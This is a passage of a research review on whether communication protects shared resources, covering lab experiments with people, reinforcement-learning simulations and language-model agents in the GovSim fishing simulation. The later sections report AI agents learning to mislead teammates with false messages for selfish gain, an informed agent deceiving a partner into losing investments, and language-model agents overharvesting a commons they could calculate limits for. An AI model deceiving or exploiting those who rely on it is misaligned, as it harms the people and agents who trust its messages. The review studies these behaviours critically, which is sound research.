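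The same thing can happen on the five-fisher lake. Suppose one fisher always takes 15 tons a month. The others each take 10 in the first month, and after that each takes the average of what he saw the other fishers take the month before. They take 11.25 tons each in the second month and try to take about 12.2 in the third, when the five fishers empty the lake. If the four could see neither his catch nor the stock, and so kept taking 10, the lake would last into the fourth month. Conditional cooperators treat a 15-ton catch as a reason to take more, whereas fishers whose only aim was to save the lake would use it to work out how much to cut.

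*Contrasting effects of information sharing on common-pool resource extraction behavior* (Dubois, Farolfi and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier experiment in which people extracted more when they saw each member's choice and earnings than when they saw only the group's total. They tended to copy whoever had earned the most, who was also the least cooperative. Dubois and colleagues estimate from previous research that almost half of people are conditional cooperators and about a third are free riders, so a typical group of five would have members of both kinds.

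The evidence from the token screen is weak, though. If limiting the view had no effect, a difference as large as Janssen's would still arise by chance about 8 times in 100. People with a limited view also had to search for tokens, which could have slowed them down regardless of what they thought of the others. A later analysis with twice as many groups found no significant effect of limiting the view.

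A full view looked more like an advantage once people could talk. With each further period of talk, the harvest rose by about 52 tokens in groups with a full view and about 20 in groups with a limited one. Without talk, the harvest fell by about 30 tokens a period in groups with a limited view and barely changed in groups with a full view.

The two kinds of group agreed on similar rules. They divided the screen into four corners and a middle, left isolated tokens alone so that new ones could grow around them, and planned to grab everything in the last 30 seconds. But groups with a limited view followed their rules less closely. Their members were more likely to take a token with few neighbors when nobody else was in sight, especially in periods with communication. A few groups addressed this by gathering their figures in the middle at the start of a period so that they could watch one another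 wait.

A promise seems to protect a resource better when others can check whether it is kept, since participants might never catch a liar when most of the screen is dark.

### When talking has a price

Laboratory experiments usually let people chat without losing harvesting time, but fishers who travel to a meeting lose time on the water. In *The effect of constrained communication and limited information*, Janssen, Tyson and Lee (2014) added 22 groups to the 22 from the 2013 study. Members of the new groups could chat only while harvesting, so they couldn't collect tokens while they typed. In groups with a limited view, messages also reached only the people in sight.

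Groups sent about 8 to 11 messages a period when chat was costly, compared with about 45 to 54 when it was free. Among groups that began in silence and had a full view, free chat raised the average harvest from 271 tokens to 480. In the twelve groups that gained costly chat after three silent periods, the average rose from 340 to 414, with every group improving by between 4% and 61%. Of the ten groups that began with costly chat and then lost it, nine collected less afterwards.

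Janssen and colleagues concluded that restricting communication had a larger effect than restricting what participants could see. However, the free-chat groups played in 2010 and the costly-chat groups in 2012, so groups were not randomly assigned, which weakens the comparison. Both sets of students came from the same university and used the same screen, so differences between the years are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

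The number of messages a group sent did not reliably predict its success. The group that improved by 61% sent 14 messages in three periods, mostly telling one another to wait and share, while another group sent 55 and improved by 9%. Some of the least successful groups sent many messages because they had emptied the screen early and had nothing else to do.

Hoffmann, Villamayor-Tomas and Lopez (2023), in *Analyzing group communication dynamics and content in a common-pool resource experiment*, charged real-life users of a shared resource for talking to each other. They recruited 100 water users from the Coello watershed in rural Colombia and put them in groups of five. Each person had 20 units to invest every round. A unit spent on extracting water earned 2 points but took 3 points out of a pool that all five split equally, for a net personal gain of 1.4 points. A unit spent elsewhere earned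 1 point and took nothing from the pool. Extraction therefore earned the individual more, but each unit spent on it left the group 1 point worse off instead of 1 point better off.

Nobody could talk in the first ten rounds. In the last ten, half the groups could hold a three-minute meeting of all five members if they raised 100 points in total, no matter who contributed. In the other half, each person could buy a place for 20 points, and only those who paid could attend. Each rule applied to ten groups, so 100 meetings were possible under each. The groups that had to raise 100 points held 8 meetings, and the groups whose members bought places individually held 17, none with all five members present.

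Once groups were allowed to talk, extraction fell significantly in eight of the twenty and rose significantly in two. Three of the eight groups with significant falls never held a meeting, while one group met seven times without reducing its extraction. On average, the twelve groups that met cut their extraction from about 30 units a round to 25, and the eight that never met went from about 30 to 28. But groups chose whether to meet, so those that did may have been readier to cut back anyway. The researchers also shrank the pool from 675 points to 450 when they introduced talk, so some of the reduction may have been a response to scarcity.

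Attendance seems to have affected what people discussed. When all five met, about a third of their statements were proposals. In smaller meetings, only 8% were, and people spent much of the time on life in the watershed or on matters unrelated to the game. A plan is less useful when some members are absent, since they won't hear it.

### When some people are served first

The users in these experiments had equal access to the resource, but on an irrigation canal the farmers upstream can take the water before it reaches anyone else. Herne, Kuyper and Lappalainen (2023), in *The Mode of Communication as a Driver*, tested the effect of communication in that situation with 168 people in groups of three at the University of Turku, in Finland. Each person received 10 points a round and decided how many to contribute to building the resource. A total contribution of 6 or less produced nothing, and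 the maximum of 30 produced a pool of 60 points. The three then took points from the pool in a fixed order, up to 30 each, so the first two could leave nothing for the third.

Some groups couldn't talk. Some could chat freely for a minute before each decision, and some had the same chat but with rules that they should give reasons, consider the others' points of view and be respectful. The pool averaged 37 points without talk, 50 with free chat and 55 with the rules. Talk also made the shares more equal. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when shares are equal and 1 when one person gets everything, fell from 0.34 without talk to 0.12 with free chat and 0.06 with the rules.

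Talk helped mostly by making the pool larger. The last person in line contributed 5.3 points on average when nobody could talk and 8.0 with free chat, presumably because he now expected to get some of it back. Talk did not reduce the number of points that the first person in line took.

Herne and colleagues also concluded that rules for discussion reduced the disadvantage of a late position more than free chat did. When people couldn't talk, they contributed about 1.3 points less for each place further back in line. Free chat reduced that gap by about 0.8 points and chat with rules by about 1.1. Only the reduction with rules was statistically significant. But the difference between the two reductions is small compared with the uncertainty in either, so the experiment doesn't show that the rules were better.

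### How large the effect is

Free chat raised harvests or pools by a third to three-quarters in these experiments, and costly chat had a smaller effect. The figures below are averages across groups. In the Hoffmann row, a fall is an improvement.

| Experiment | Kind of talk | People per group | Measure | Without talk | With talk available | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janssen and colleagues | Free chat, full view | 5 | Tokens harvested | 271 | 480 | +77% |
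| Janssen and colleagues | Chat that costs harvesting time | 5 | Tokens harvested | 340 | 414 | +22% |
| Herne and colleagues | Free chat | 3 | Points in the pool | 37 | 50 | +35% |
| Herne and colleagues | Chat with rules | 3 | Points in the pool | 37 | 55 | +47% |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Meetings that cost points | 5 | Units extracted | 30 | 26 | −14% |

The percentages depend partly on the game. In Janssen's game, a token left on the screen helps new ones grow, so a little restraint early in the period yields several times as many tokens later. In the Colombian game, each unit of restraint is worth the same, and groups were extracting only about 30 of a possible 100 units before they could talk, which left less room to improve. Herne and colleagues compared separate groups, while the other rows compare the same groups before and after they could talk, so practice may account for some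 of the change in those rows. Practice probably doesn't explain Janssen's result, because groups that stayed silent tended to do worse from one period to the next.

Nearly all of this communication was typed. Ostrom's early groups met face to face, which may work better. Herne and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Balliet that supports this view and another experiment that found no such advantage.

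### Whether talk corrects the arithmetic

If talk helped only by correcting people's arithmetic about how the tokens grow, the benefit should last after the chat closes. In the 2014 analysis, groups that started with talk and then lost it earned significantly less afterwards, so talk must have been doing something besides teaching. (There was no such drop in the smaller 2010 experiment.) The players had also practiced alone for four minutes before the game began.

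The messages fit this reading. Janssen and colleagues sorted those from the groups with costly chat and found that successful groups often combined promises with statements about what everybody ought to do. Groups that did badly often spent their time explaining the experiment, perhaps because someone was confused. Explaining may still have helped these groups, but it wasn't enough.

Miscalculation matters more when the resource changes. Baggio, Freeman and colleagues (2019), in *The importance of cognitive diversity for sustaining the commons*, gave groups of four a similar screen of tokens and let every group chat before each round. After three rounds, the tokens' growth rate halved in some groups and doubled in others. Nobody told the players about the change, so a group that kept to its old agreement after growth halved could overharvest by mistake.

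The researchers estimated each group's general intelligence from its average score on college admission tests. They also used a short story to test how well people could infer what others think and intend, and scored each group by its weakest member. When growth slowed, groups strong in both abilities kept their tokens for longer and harvested closer to the best possible amount. Groups strong in only one put more pressure on the resource. When growth sped up, only a group's record in the previous round significantly predicted how long its tokens lasted.

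Baggio and colleagues suggest that a group needs both abilities because it has to notice that its limit is out of date and then negotiate a new one. If so, miscalculation and failed communication can both contribute to the same collapse, since a member who spots the problem still has to persuade the others. The study can't confirm this, because it didn't assign abilities to participants, who may also have differed in other ways. It also had no comparison groups that couldn't communicate, so it can't show how much of the adjustment depended on talk.

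### One member's silence

These experiments give good evidence that communication protects a commons, but they don't show that one silent member is enough to destroy the commons, because the others can still make a plan.

Dubois and colleagues addressed the question more directly by letting some participants decide what to reveal. Their 104 participants played in groups of four for 20 rounds and took between 0 and 10 tokens each round. If everybody took 5, each earned 7.5 points. If one person took 10 while the others took 5, that person earned about 18 points and the others about 3 each. If everybody took 10, nobody earned anything. Participants couldn't chat, but they always saw the group's total. In some groups, the computer also showed what each member had taken, without names. In others, members chose whether to show their own number, and in a third set they could show a false one.

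Groups with compulsory disclosure did worst, taking an average of 9.2 tokens per person, compared with 8.7 in groups whose members could lie and 8.4 in groups with voluntary disclosure. This suggests that silence was not the main danger. People who revealed their harvests honestly tended to take less than those who hid them, so voluntary disclosure made the group look more restrained than it was. That may have encouraged conditional cooperators to take less. In this setting, a greedy member could do less harm by hiding a large harvest than by revealing it.

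The benefit of voluntary disclosure was small, and in every version extraction climbed toward the maximum of 10. The benefit may also be partly due to chance, because groups with voluntary disclosure were already taking less in the first round, before anyone had seen anyone else's number. The test statistic reported for the main comparison, 4.19, is larger than comparing eight groups with nine could produce. The researchers therefore probably treated players as independent even though members of a group influence one another, which would make the difference look more certain than it is.

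People who lied about their harvest took more than those who told the truth or stayed silent. The harvests they falsely reported were close to 5, the amount that would have been best for the group. Each player chose both a harvest and what to say about it, so greedy people may simply have been more willing to lie, and the result doesn't establish that lying is more destructive than silence. To isolate the effect of the lie itself, an experiment would have to script the harvests so that liars and silent members took the same amount.

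The Colombian meetings for paying members are the closest example of a group with one person missing from the conversation. In two groups, four of the five members met as soon as they could, and extraction over the next ten rounds was about a third lower than before, despite the fifth member's absence. However, the fifth member of each group chose to stay away, and nobody set how much water they took.

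## Simulations with reinforcement-learning agents

A reinforcement-learning agent is a program that tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and gradually shifts toward the actions that earned more. Unlike people in an experiment, it starts with no concept of a promise or a fair share. An agent on the five-fisher lake might get one point for each ton it lands. At first it would choose its catches at random. Later it would mostly choose catches that had earned high rewards, but it would still try an occasional random one in case it did better. Future rewards also count, at a discount. If the discount is 1% a step, a ton landed 100 steps from now is worth about 0.37 tons today, so even an agent rewarded only for its own catch can gain by leaving fish in the water. But the agent starts with no information that fish breed. It has to learn this while the other agents are changing their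 own habits, so a catch that was safe early in training can be ruinous later.

### Twelve agents in an orchard

Perolat, Leibo and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, had reinforcement-learning agents pick apples in a game that later researchers call Harvest. It resembles the on-screen token game that Janssen used with people. Apples regrow faster where more apples remain nearby, and a patch picked clean stays bare until the episode ends, after 1,000 steps. Each agent sees only the part of the map around it. Janssen's players could pay to fine one another, whereas agents in Harvest can fire a beam that removes a rival from the game for 25 steps. The beam doesn't directly change anyone's score, but its target misses the chance to pick apples and the agent firing it loses a little time.

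A single agent's score doesn't show how the group is doing, so Perolat and colleagues used four measures:

- Efficiency is the total reward that all the agents collect, divided by the number of steps in the episode.
- Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, so it is 1 when every agent collects the same amount.
- Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect their apples.
- Peace is the average number of agents that are in the game, and not in time-out, at any step.

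For example, if twelve agents each spend 100 of the 1,000 steps in time-out, peace is 10.8. If they pick apples steadily to the end, sustainability is about 500, and if they strip the orchard in the first 200 steps, it is at most 200. Sustainability measures only when apples are picked, so it has to be read together with efficiency. Agents that pick very few apples, spread evenly over the episode, also score about 500.

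Training went through three phases. For about 900 episodes, the agents wandered around picking the apples they came across and learned not to use the beam. The orchard stayed healthy, and the group collected nearly as many apples as it ever would. Then the agents became good at picking apples, and the orchard collapsed. At the worst point, they stripped it bare by about halfway through each episode and collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random. From about episode 1,500, efficiency and sustainability rose again, eventually to slightly above their original level, while peace declined.

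Fighting caused the recovery. Agents discovered that removing a rival when apples were scarce left more for them, and they later did the same when apples were plentiful. With some agents always in time-out, fewer were picking. Fighting would protect the lake in the same way. Five boats each landing 20 tons a month would empty it at once, but if fights kept three in harbor at any time, the other two would land 40 tons a month, which a full lake can sustain. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents learned much less sustainable habits.

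The agents had no message channel, so lies or broken promises can't have caused the collapse, and an agreement can't have caused the recovery. Both resulted from how many agents were harvesting and how fast. This doesn't show that communication would have been useless, since no version of the experiment included it. By the late stage of training, the agents would have had something to negotiate. An agent that used the beam always earned more than one that didn't, so the only stable outcome was for all of them to use it, but average earnings would have been highest if seven agents had not used it.

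Miscalculation is a less likely explanation here than in the language-model groups, because an agent alone on a small map learned to harvest sustainably, and the same learning method failed only when there were rivals. This comparison is an imperfect control because rivals also make learning harder. An agent with rivals can't easily tell whether an apple failed to regrow because of its own picking or another agent's.

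In another version, only one of the twelve agents had the beam. It took over a small territory, kept the others out and harvested sustainably inside it, while the other eleven depleted most of the rest of the map. Maps with walls made territories easier to defend and the results more unequal. On one map, the first agent to learn how to keep the others out stayed ahead throughout training.

### A signal with no meaning

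Agents that can't communicate may still be able to take turns if they all see the same signal. Danassis, Erden and Faltings (2021), in *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal*, tested this with between 2 and 64 agents in a simulated fishery. At every step, each agent chose how hard to fish. It could see its own previous effort and reward, but not the stock, the other agents or their catches. In some runs the agents also saw a number that was unrelated to the fishery and cycled in a fixed order, like the days of the week. In the other runs the number never changed, so it carried no information. The rewards and learning method were the same in both conditions.

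When fish are scarce in this model, those left in the water multiply by about 2.7 by the next step. A fleet that always takes more than about 63% of the stock therefore wipes it out, because the remaining 37% can't grow back to where it started. The share that a fleet takes at full effort depends on how rich the fishery is relative to the number of agents, which Danassis and colleagues described with a multiplier. At a multiplier of 1, full effort by every agent takes 63% of the fish each step, so any richer fishery survives whatever the agents do. At 0.63, full effort takes all the fish in one step.

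Below a multiplier of 1, the agents have to learn restraint. The cycling number widened the range of multipliers at which they kept the fishery alive for all 500 steps by 46% on average, with increases from 17% to 300%. (For example, if the agents kept the fishery alive down to a multiplier of 0.8 without the number and 0.7 with it, the range would grow from 0.2 to 0.3, a 50% increase.) With 32 or 64 agents, fisheries that full effort would have destroyed survived only if the agents had the number.

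Total earnings rose by 258% on average and by 3,306% in the most extreme case. These percentages are hard to interpret because a fishery that collapses early earns very little, so even a small increase produces a large percentage gain. In fisheries richer than the safe limit, the gain eventually fell below 10%.

The agents used the number to take turns. In one run with four agents, the first and third fished when it was 1 or 3, and the second and fourth when it was 2 or 4. Without the number, all four fished at every step at about 40% of full effort. In a run with two agents and three numbers, one agent fished on the first number, the other fished on the second, and both rested on the third, which gave the stock time to recover. Having more numbers than agents also tended to raise earnings, perhaps because it made such rests possible.

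This is good evidence that greed alone didn't cause the collapses that the signal prevented. Every agent was rewarded only for its own catch, with or without the signal. The signal carried no information about how many fish there were or what any agent intended. It gave the agents something to coordinate on, which was enough to prevent collapse in many fisheries.

However, it may also have made learning easier, because the effects of the other agents' fishing are easier to detect when some agents rest. With a second learning method, Danassis and colleagues found no sustainable habits in any fishery, with or without the signal, so the outcome can also depend on how agents learn. The signal is a number that comes from outside the group, so no agent can falsify it. But all the agents learned to take turns together, so the results don't show whether turn-taking would survive an agent that fished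 every day.

### Getting agents to use a channel

Agents that are given a way to send messages may not learn to use it. Messages are random at the start of training, so the agents can settle into a babbling equilibrium before any of them has learned to send useful ones.

In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2019) tried to help agents avoid collapse by giving them an extra reward for influencing what others did. They used two games, Harvest and Cleanup. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents spend time cleaning a river. Agents that earned the extra reward through their messages learned faster, and for most of training they collected significantly more as a group.

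When agents were rewarded for influencing others, the agents influenced most often tended to earn more themselves, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. This suggests that the reward did not produce manipulators. Jaques and colleagues argue that a listener who gains nothing from a message learns to ignore it, so over repeated games the sender can influence others only by telling them something useful. The weaker correlation in Harvest, the game with a resource that agents can exhaust, leaves room for other explanations.

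The extra reward also changed the agents' objective, so the larger harvests don't measure the value of the channel alone. They do suggest that when learning agents gain nothing from a channel in an experiment, the reason may be that they never learned to use it.

### Agents that learn to mislead

Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, examined how a selfish agent affects a cooperative team. They first trained a team to cooperate using messages. Then they replaced one agent with a new one, which they trained to maximize only its own reward while the other agents stayed unchanged. The new agent could send messages in one version of the experiment but not in the other. Finally, they retrained the other agents in response to the new agent that sent messages.

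In two of the three tasks, six agents explored a map, and each square rewarded only the first agent to enter it. The rewards were not renewed, so one agent's gain left less for the others. In the third task, sixteen agents had to reach separate goals without getting in one another's way. The table gives average rewards per agent.

| Task | Who | Everyone cooperative | One selfish agent, silent | One selfish agent, sending messages | After the others retrain |
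|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring a whole map | Teammates | 67.1 | 58.6 | 45.6 | 60.8 |
| | Selfish agent | – | 45.5 | 103.7 | 32.9 |
| Exploring half a map | Teammates | 52.9 | 47.5 | 34.8 | 50.8 |
| | Selfish agent | – | 27.6 | 90.9 | 10.4 |
| Reaching separate goals | Teammates | 29.1 | 28.0 | 8.9 | 27.1 |
| | Selfish agent | – | 17.8 | 37.7 | 5.6 |

In every task, the selfish agent did more harm when it could send messages than when it could not. It learned to do this without being programmed to lie, because some messages led its teammates to act in ways that left more for itself. Blumenkamp and Prorok also trained a program to reconstruct an agent's observations from its messages. The program did significantly worse with the selfish agent's messages, which suggests that they no longer described its surroundings in the way the team expected.

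The reward totals show two kinds of harm. On the whole map, the five teammates together lost 65 points when the selfish agent could send messages, and it gained about 58. On the half map, they lost about 64 and it gained about 63. In both cases, the messages mostly moved reward from the team to the selfish agent. When the agents had separate goals, though, the fifteen teammates lost about 287 points and the selfish agent gained only 20. It couldn't have taken what they lost, so this is much clearer evidence that false messages can do damage without depletion. Even so, agents in that task could physically block one another, and the selfish agent may have moved differently when it could send messages.

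The selfish agent could easily mislead its teammates because they had learned to trust messages when every agent was honest, and at first they couldn't adapt. After retraining, they recovered most of what they had lost, and the selfish agent ended up with less than it had earned without communicating. But only one side learned at a time. If both had kept learning, the selfish agent might have found new ways to mislead its teammates, or they might have learned to ignore all messages.

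An agent that knows more than the others can gain an advantage in a different way. In *Emergent Cooperation and Deception in Public Good Games*, Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2023) trained pairs of agents that each had 4 coins and could put all or none of them into a common pot. The pot was multiplied by a set factor, then split equally. With a multiplier of 1.5, each agent finished with 6 coins if both invested, while a lone investor finished with 3 and its partner with 7. With a multiplier of 0.5, the pair lost coins by investing.

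When both agents had a slightly inaccurate view of the multiplier, messages helped. At a multiplier of 1.5, they raised how often the agents invested from 20% to 54%, or from 16% to 65% if the agents also kept a statistical model of their own uncertainty. But when one agent knew the multiplier exactly and the other had only a very rough idea of it, the informed agent learned to use its messages to get the other to invest. At 1.5, the uninformed agent's investment rate rose from 36% to 96%, while the informed agent invested only 17% of the time. At 0.5, where nobody should invest, the uninformed agent's rate rose from 17% to 95%.

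The losses differed greatly between those rates. At 0.5, the deceived agent's average payoff fell from about 3.5 coins to 1.2, and the pair's total fell from 7.7 to 5.9. At 1.5, the deceived agent lost only about 0.1 coins and the pair's total rose from 8.7 to 10.3, with the deceiver taking all of the gain. Deception is unfair in both cases, but it harms the group only in the first. A fisher who falsely warned that the fish in a lake were nearly gone might scare the others into restraint, take more than his share, and still leave the stock larger than if he had kept quiet.

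Orzan and colleagues added a training term that pushed agents to react to messages, which made them easier to fool than they might otherwise have been. Agents that modeled their own uncertainty were harder to fool. At 0.5, messages raised their investment rate only from 36% to 47%.

Messages could also do harm when agents were fully informed. In groups of three such agents with a multiplier of 3.5, each agent does best by investing, regardless of what the others do. They invested 95% of the time without messages and 33% of the time with them. The pressure to react to messages may have distracted them from a decision that didn't require communication. Orzan and colleagues describe the three-agent results as matching those for pairs, which doesn't fit the drop to 33%.

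### Malfunction and exploration

Newer studies look at failures that involve neither greed nor deceit. In Pina and De Silva's *Exploring Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Under Agent Malfunction* (2025), four agents share a reward for cutting down twelve trees in 100 steps. Some trees need one agent and others need up to four at once. Partway through training, one agent begins to act at random. The task isn't a commons, because the agents share the reward and none gains by taking more, but it shows how much damage an agent can do by acting at random.

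Performance dropped abruptly in every team, with or without messages. Teams recovered only when the faulty agent returned to normal, and those with messages recovered faster. Pina and De Silva think the faulty agent's messages probably confused the others. Their results give only limited support for this, since teams that communicated still tended to do slightly better than silent ones throughout the malfunction. The loss of a worker alone explains much of the drop, because three agents can't cut a tree that needs four.

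In a further test, the researchers also garbled the messages. The team still learned the task if the faulty agent recovered and failed if it didn't, so the agent's behavior seems to have mattered more than the quality of the messages. But the garbling was weak. It used a fixed, reversible mathematical transformation, so the agents could in principle have learned to read the messages anyway. Random or false messages would have been a harder test.

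Weng and Lee (2026), in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, simulated 900 agents on a grid, with no messages and no disruptive agent. Each agent repeatedly played a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbors. All 900 used the same neural network to choose between cooperating and defecting, and the network learned from all of their experiences. Designers often share a network in this way because it reduces the computation needed to train large groups. The researchers varied how randomly the agents acted during training, then stopped the learning and measured cooperation with the same low level of randomness in every case.

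Cooperation fell steadily as exploration increased, even with the payoffs held constant. The final test was equally random for all agents, so the decline came from what the network had learned. As exploration increased, the network's estimates of the value of cooperating and of defecting moved closer together until they were almost indistinguishable. Training was stable throughout, so the agents reliably converged on a poor policy.

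Weng and Lee conclude that the collapse depends on both exploration and payoffs. With little exploration, cooperation survived even payoffs that favored defection, but with more, it broke down sooner as the payoffs became harsher. The effect of exploration also depends on how agents learn, since a small amount had helped cooperation in the model by Song, Shen and colleagues, where agents copied successful neighbors.

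Cooperation declined with more exploration partly because each agent saw only its own last move and those of its four neighbors, so it couldn't tell a neighbor that had turned hostile from one that was experimenting. When Weng and Lee gave the network the level of exploration and the stage of training as inputs, the decline disappeared. Splitting the agents into ten groups with separate networks also changed the pattern, but cooperation in those groups was much lower to begin with, so it is hard to call that a remedy.

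This failure is closest to miscalculation, because the agents draw the wrong lesson from too little experience and no message has misled them. Weng and Lee's game has no stock, so their result can't show how exploration would affect a lake. Mistakes would probably do more lasting damage there, because the fish can't recover once they are all gone, even if the agents later learn better habits. Danassis and colleagues make a similar point about their poorest fisheries, where exploration can be catastrophic because a single step of full effort by everyone leaves no fish. The random agents in Harvest did no such damage only because they were bad at finding apples.

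### Holding the harvest fixed

None of these studies holds a disruptive agent's harvest fixed while changing only its messages. Danassis and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of a signal, since they changed nothing else about the fishery, but the signal worked by changing everyone's harvest. Their design is the right way to measure how much coordination helps a group, but it doesn't show how much of the harm done by one greedy agent comes from its catch and how much from its messages.

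Blumenkamp and Prorok varied one agent's ability to send messages. But when the selfish agent could send them, its take more than doubled, from 45.5 to 103.7 on the whole map, so the others lost out both because it misled them and because it had claimed more squares. Blumenkamp and Prorok also tested a cooperative team in which nobody could communicate, but not one in which a single cooperative member was silent while the others still exchanged messages. Without that test, we can't tell how much of the drop in the teammates' average, from 67.1 to 58.6, came from one agent being selfish and how much from it being silent.

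A simulation could fill this gap more easily than a laboratory could. An experimenter could put a scripted agent in Harvest, have it remove the same number of apples from the same places in every run, and vary whether it sends honest messages, false messages or none. The program would have to reserve the scripted agent's apples in advance rather than just replay a trained agent's recorded path, because the other agents would respond to the messages and might reach some of those apples first. They would still be free to change how much they harvested from the rest. They would also need to have learned to use messages before the test, or the experiment would mostly measure whether they paid attention to them.

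## Language-model agents with and without communication

Results from language-model agents are hard to interpret, partly because many models ruin a shared resource even when they are free to talk. In principle, these agents should give a cleaner test of how a lack of communication affects a group than reinforcement-learning agents, which start with meaningless signals and may never learn to use them. Language models can propose a catch limit in plain English in the first month, and a researcher can remove the discussion without retraining them.

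### A year in GovSim

Piatti and colleagues' fishing simulation follows the rules of the five-fisher lake, and each run lasts up to 12 months. If the agents ask for more fish than the lake holds, the program hands out the available fish at random, one ton at a time. After the fishing, a simulated mayor reads out what each fisher caught, and the agents discuss it. Each agent is instructed to optimize its income over many months.

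Two other scenarios use the same rules and numbers, including 100 units for a full resource. In one, shepherds send flocks to a pasture with 100 hectares of grass, and each flock eats one hectare a month. In the other, factory owners share a river, and each pallet of widgets they make pollutes 1% of the water.

The table shows the survival rate, meaning the share of runs in which the resource lasted all 12 months. Each model had five runs of each story.

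| Model | Lake | Pasture | River | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 20% | 40% | 53.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 80% | 0% | 46.7% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 100% | 0% | 20% | 40.0% |
| Qwen-110B | 40% | 0% | 20% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 6.7% |

Every other model failed in every run. Most of the smaller ones emptied the resource in the first month, so their agents finished with 20 units each on average, a fifth of a full lake. All of these models came out by mid-2024, so the scores are a historical baseline and only weak evidence about the best models today.

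Greed alone does not easily explain the differences between stories. GPT-4-turbo preserved the lake in every run and the pasture in none, although the payoffs were identical. Claude 3 Opus preserved the pasture in four of five runs but ruined the river in the first month of every run. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the lake is easier because agents must track only one quantity, fish, rather than two, such as sheep and grass. The failures would then be errors of calculation, but this doesn't explain why Claude 3 Opus did at least as well with sheep as with fish. The story might also change how willing a model is to hold back.

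### Silencing the whole group

Piatti and colleagues removed the discussion for the four models with survival rates above 10%. Over-usage, their measure of how often agents take more than they should, rose from about 24% to about 45%, averaged over the four models and three stories. The paper gives the increase as 22% in one passage and 21% in another, both in percentage points.

Survival time changed much less. The table gives the average number of months the resource lasted, out of 12.

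| Model | Lake, talk | Lake, silent | Pasture, talk | Pasture, silent | River, talk | River, silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.0 | 12.0 | 6.6 | 4.0 | 9.2 | 2.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 9.6 | 10.5 | 10.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 12.0 | 12.0 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 5.8 | 2.8 |
| Qwen-110B | 6.6 | 10.2 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 3.0 |

Silent groups lasted about a month less on average, a difference that would arise by chance about 11 times in 100 if silence had no effect. Silence shortened survival in five of the twelve comparisons and lengthened it in five. In the other two, groups reached the 12-month limit with or without communication. Without communication, Claude 3 Opus groups lasted almost eight months less in the pasture and GPT-4o groups almost seven months less on the river, but Qwen-110B groups lasted more than three months longer on the lake. Several of these gaps could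 be due to chance, because each average comes from about five runs, which often ended at very different times.

Over-usage counts individual catches, so it can rise without any loss of fish. If one fisher takes 12 tons and another takes 8, the first has exceeded a fair share, but the stock is no worse off than if each had taken 10. Something similar happened when GPT-4o agents fished without communicating. Almost a third of their catches were too large by the published measure, yet the fish stock survived in every run. Silent groups also divided their harvest less equally, a statistically reliable difference. In the fishing scenario, communication may have done more to equalize shares than to preserve the stock.

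The ablation removed the agents' chance to negotiate, and may also have kept them from learning what each fisher caught. The mayor announces the catches at the start of the discussion, and Piatti and colleagues don't say whether silent groups still heard the announcement. If they didn't, the agents could have worked out the group's total catch from the fall in the stock, but not how much each fisher took. GovSim has a setting that stops the mayor from reporting catches, so an experimenter could vary discussion and catch reports separately.

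### A problem with the over-usage figures

The case for communication in GovSim depends heavily on how over-usage is defined. The paper's formula compares each agent's catch with the limit for the whole group, which is 50 tons when the lake is full. In the reminders that agents receive, the same symbol stands for one agent's share, or 10 tons. The second reading makes more sense, since an agent that takes 30 tons from a full lake is plainly overusing it.

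Neither reading fits the percentages for groups that could talk. Claude 3 Haiku emptied the lake in the first month of every run, so each run contained only five catches and over-usage had to be a multiple of 20%. The reported figure is 35.71% in every run, which is 5 out of 14, rounded. The calculation may have divided the number of excessive catches by the number of all recorded actions, including messages.

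The figures for silent groups don't have this problem. GPT-4o's silent fishers lasted 12 months in all five runs and made 300 catches, and 31.67% of 300 is 95. Fishers who could talk also made 300 catches, but the reported 0.35% of 300 isn't a whole number. If messages were included in the count, talking groups would seem more restrained than silent ones even if both caught the same amounts.

This wouldn't reverse every comparison. Even if the true figure for GPT-4o's fishing groups that talked were three times as high, it would be about 1%, far below the silent groups' 32%. But in the pasture, GPT-4-turbo's over-usage was 35% with talk and 74% without, so tripling or nearly tripling the first figure would reverse the order. Survival times are safer evidence because they don't depend on this calculation, and they show a smaller and less certain benefit from talk.

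### Knowing the limit and not using it

Some of the models could state the sustainable limit but did not keep to it. Piatti and colleagues gave each model sets of 150 questions outside the simulation. In one set, they asked for the largest equal catch that would leave the stock undiminished. In another, they described the same situation and asked only how much the model would take. The table gives each model's averages over the three stories and how long groups of that model lasted in GovSim, first without and then with a reminder about the limit.

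| Model | Works out the limit when asked | Chooses a sustainable amount | Months survived | Months survived with the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 30% | 9.3 | 12.0 |
| Qwen-110B | 55% | 25% | 4.5 | 12.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | 98% | 2% | 1.0 | 8.3 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 12% | 0% | 1.0 | 8.2 |

Llama-3-70B almost never stayed within the limit when asked to choose a catch, even though it almost always worked out the limit correctly when asked for it, so poor arithmetic can't be the reason. Either the model favored a larger catch or it didn't work out the limit before choosing. Claude 3 Haiku usually couldn't work out the limit when asked.

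The reminder helps distinguish between these explanations. It added one sentence to each agent's memory, stating that the resource would shrink by the next month if everyone took more than a given amount. The idea comes from universalization, the term in moral philosophy for asking "what if everybody did that?" Across the models tested, the reminder added about four months of survival and 29 units of harvest per agent.

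An agent that wanted the extra fish would have little reason to change its mind when told the number, so the improvement is good evidence of miscalculation, if that includes failing to calculate. The reminder helped both the model that knew the limit and the one that didn't. With the reminder, Llama-3-70B survived every run on the lake and the river, but it still emptied the pasture in the first month of every run.

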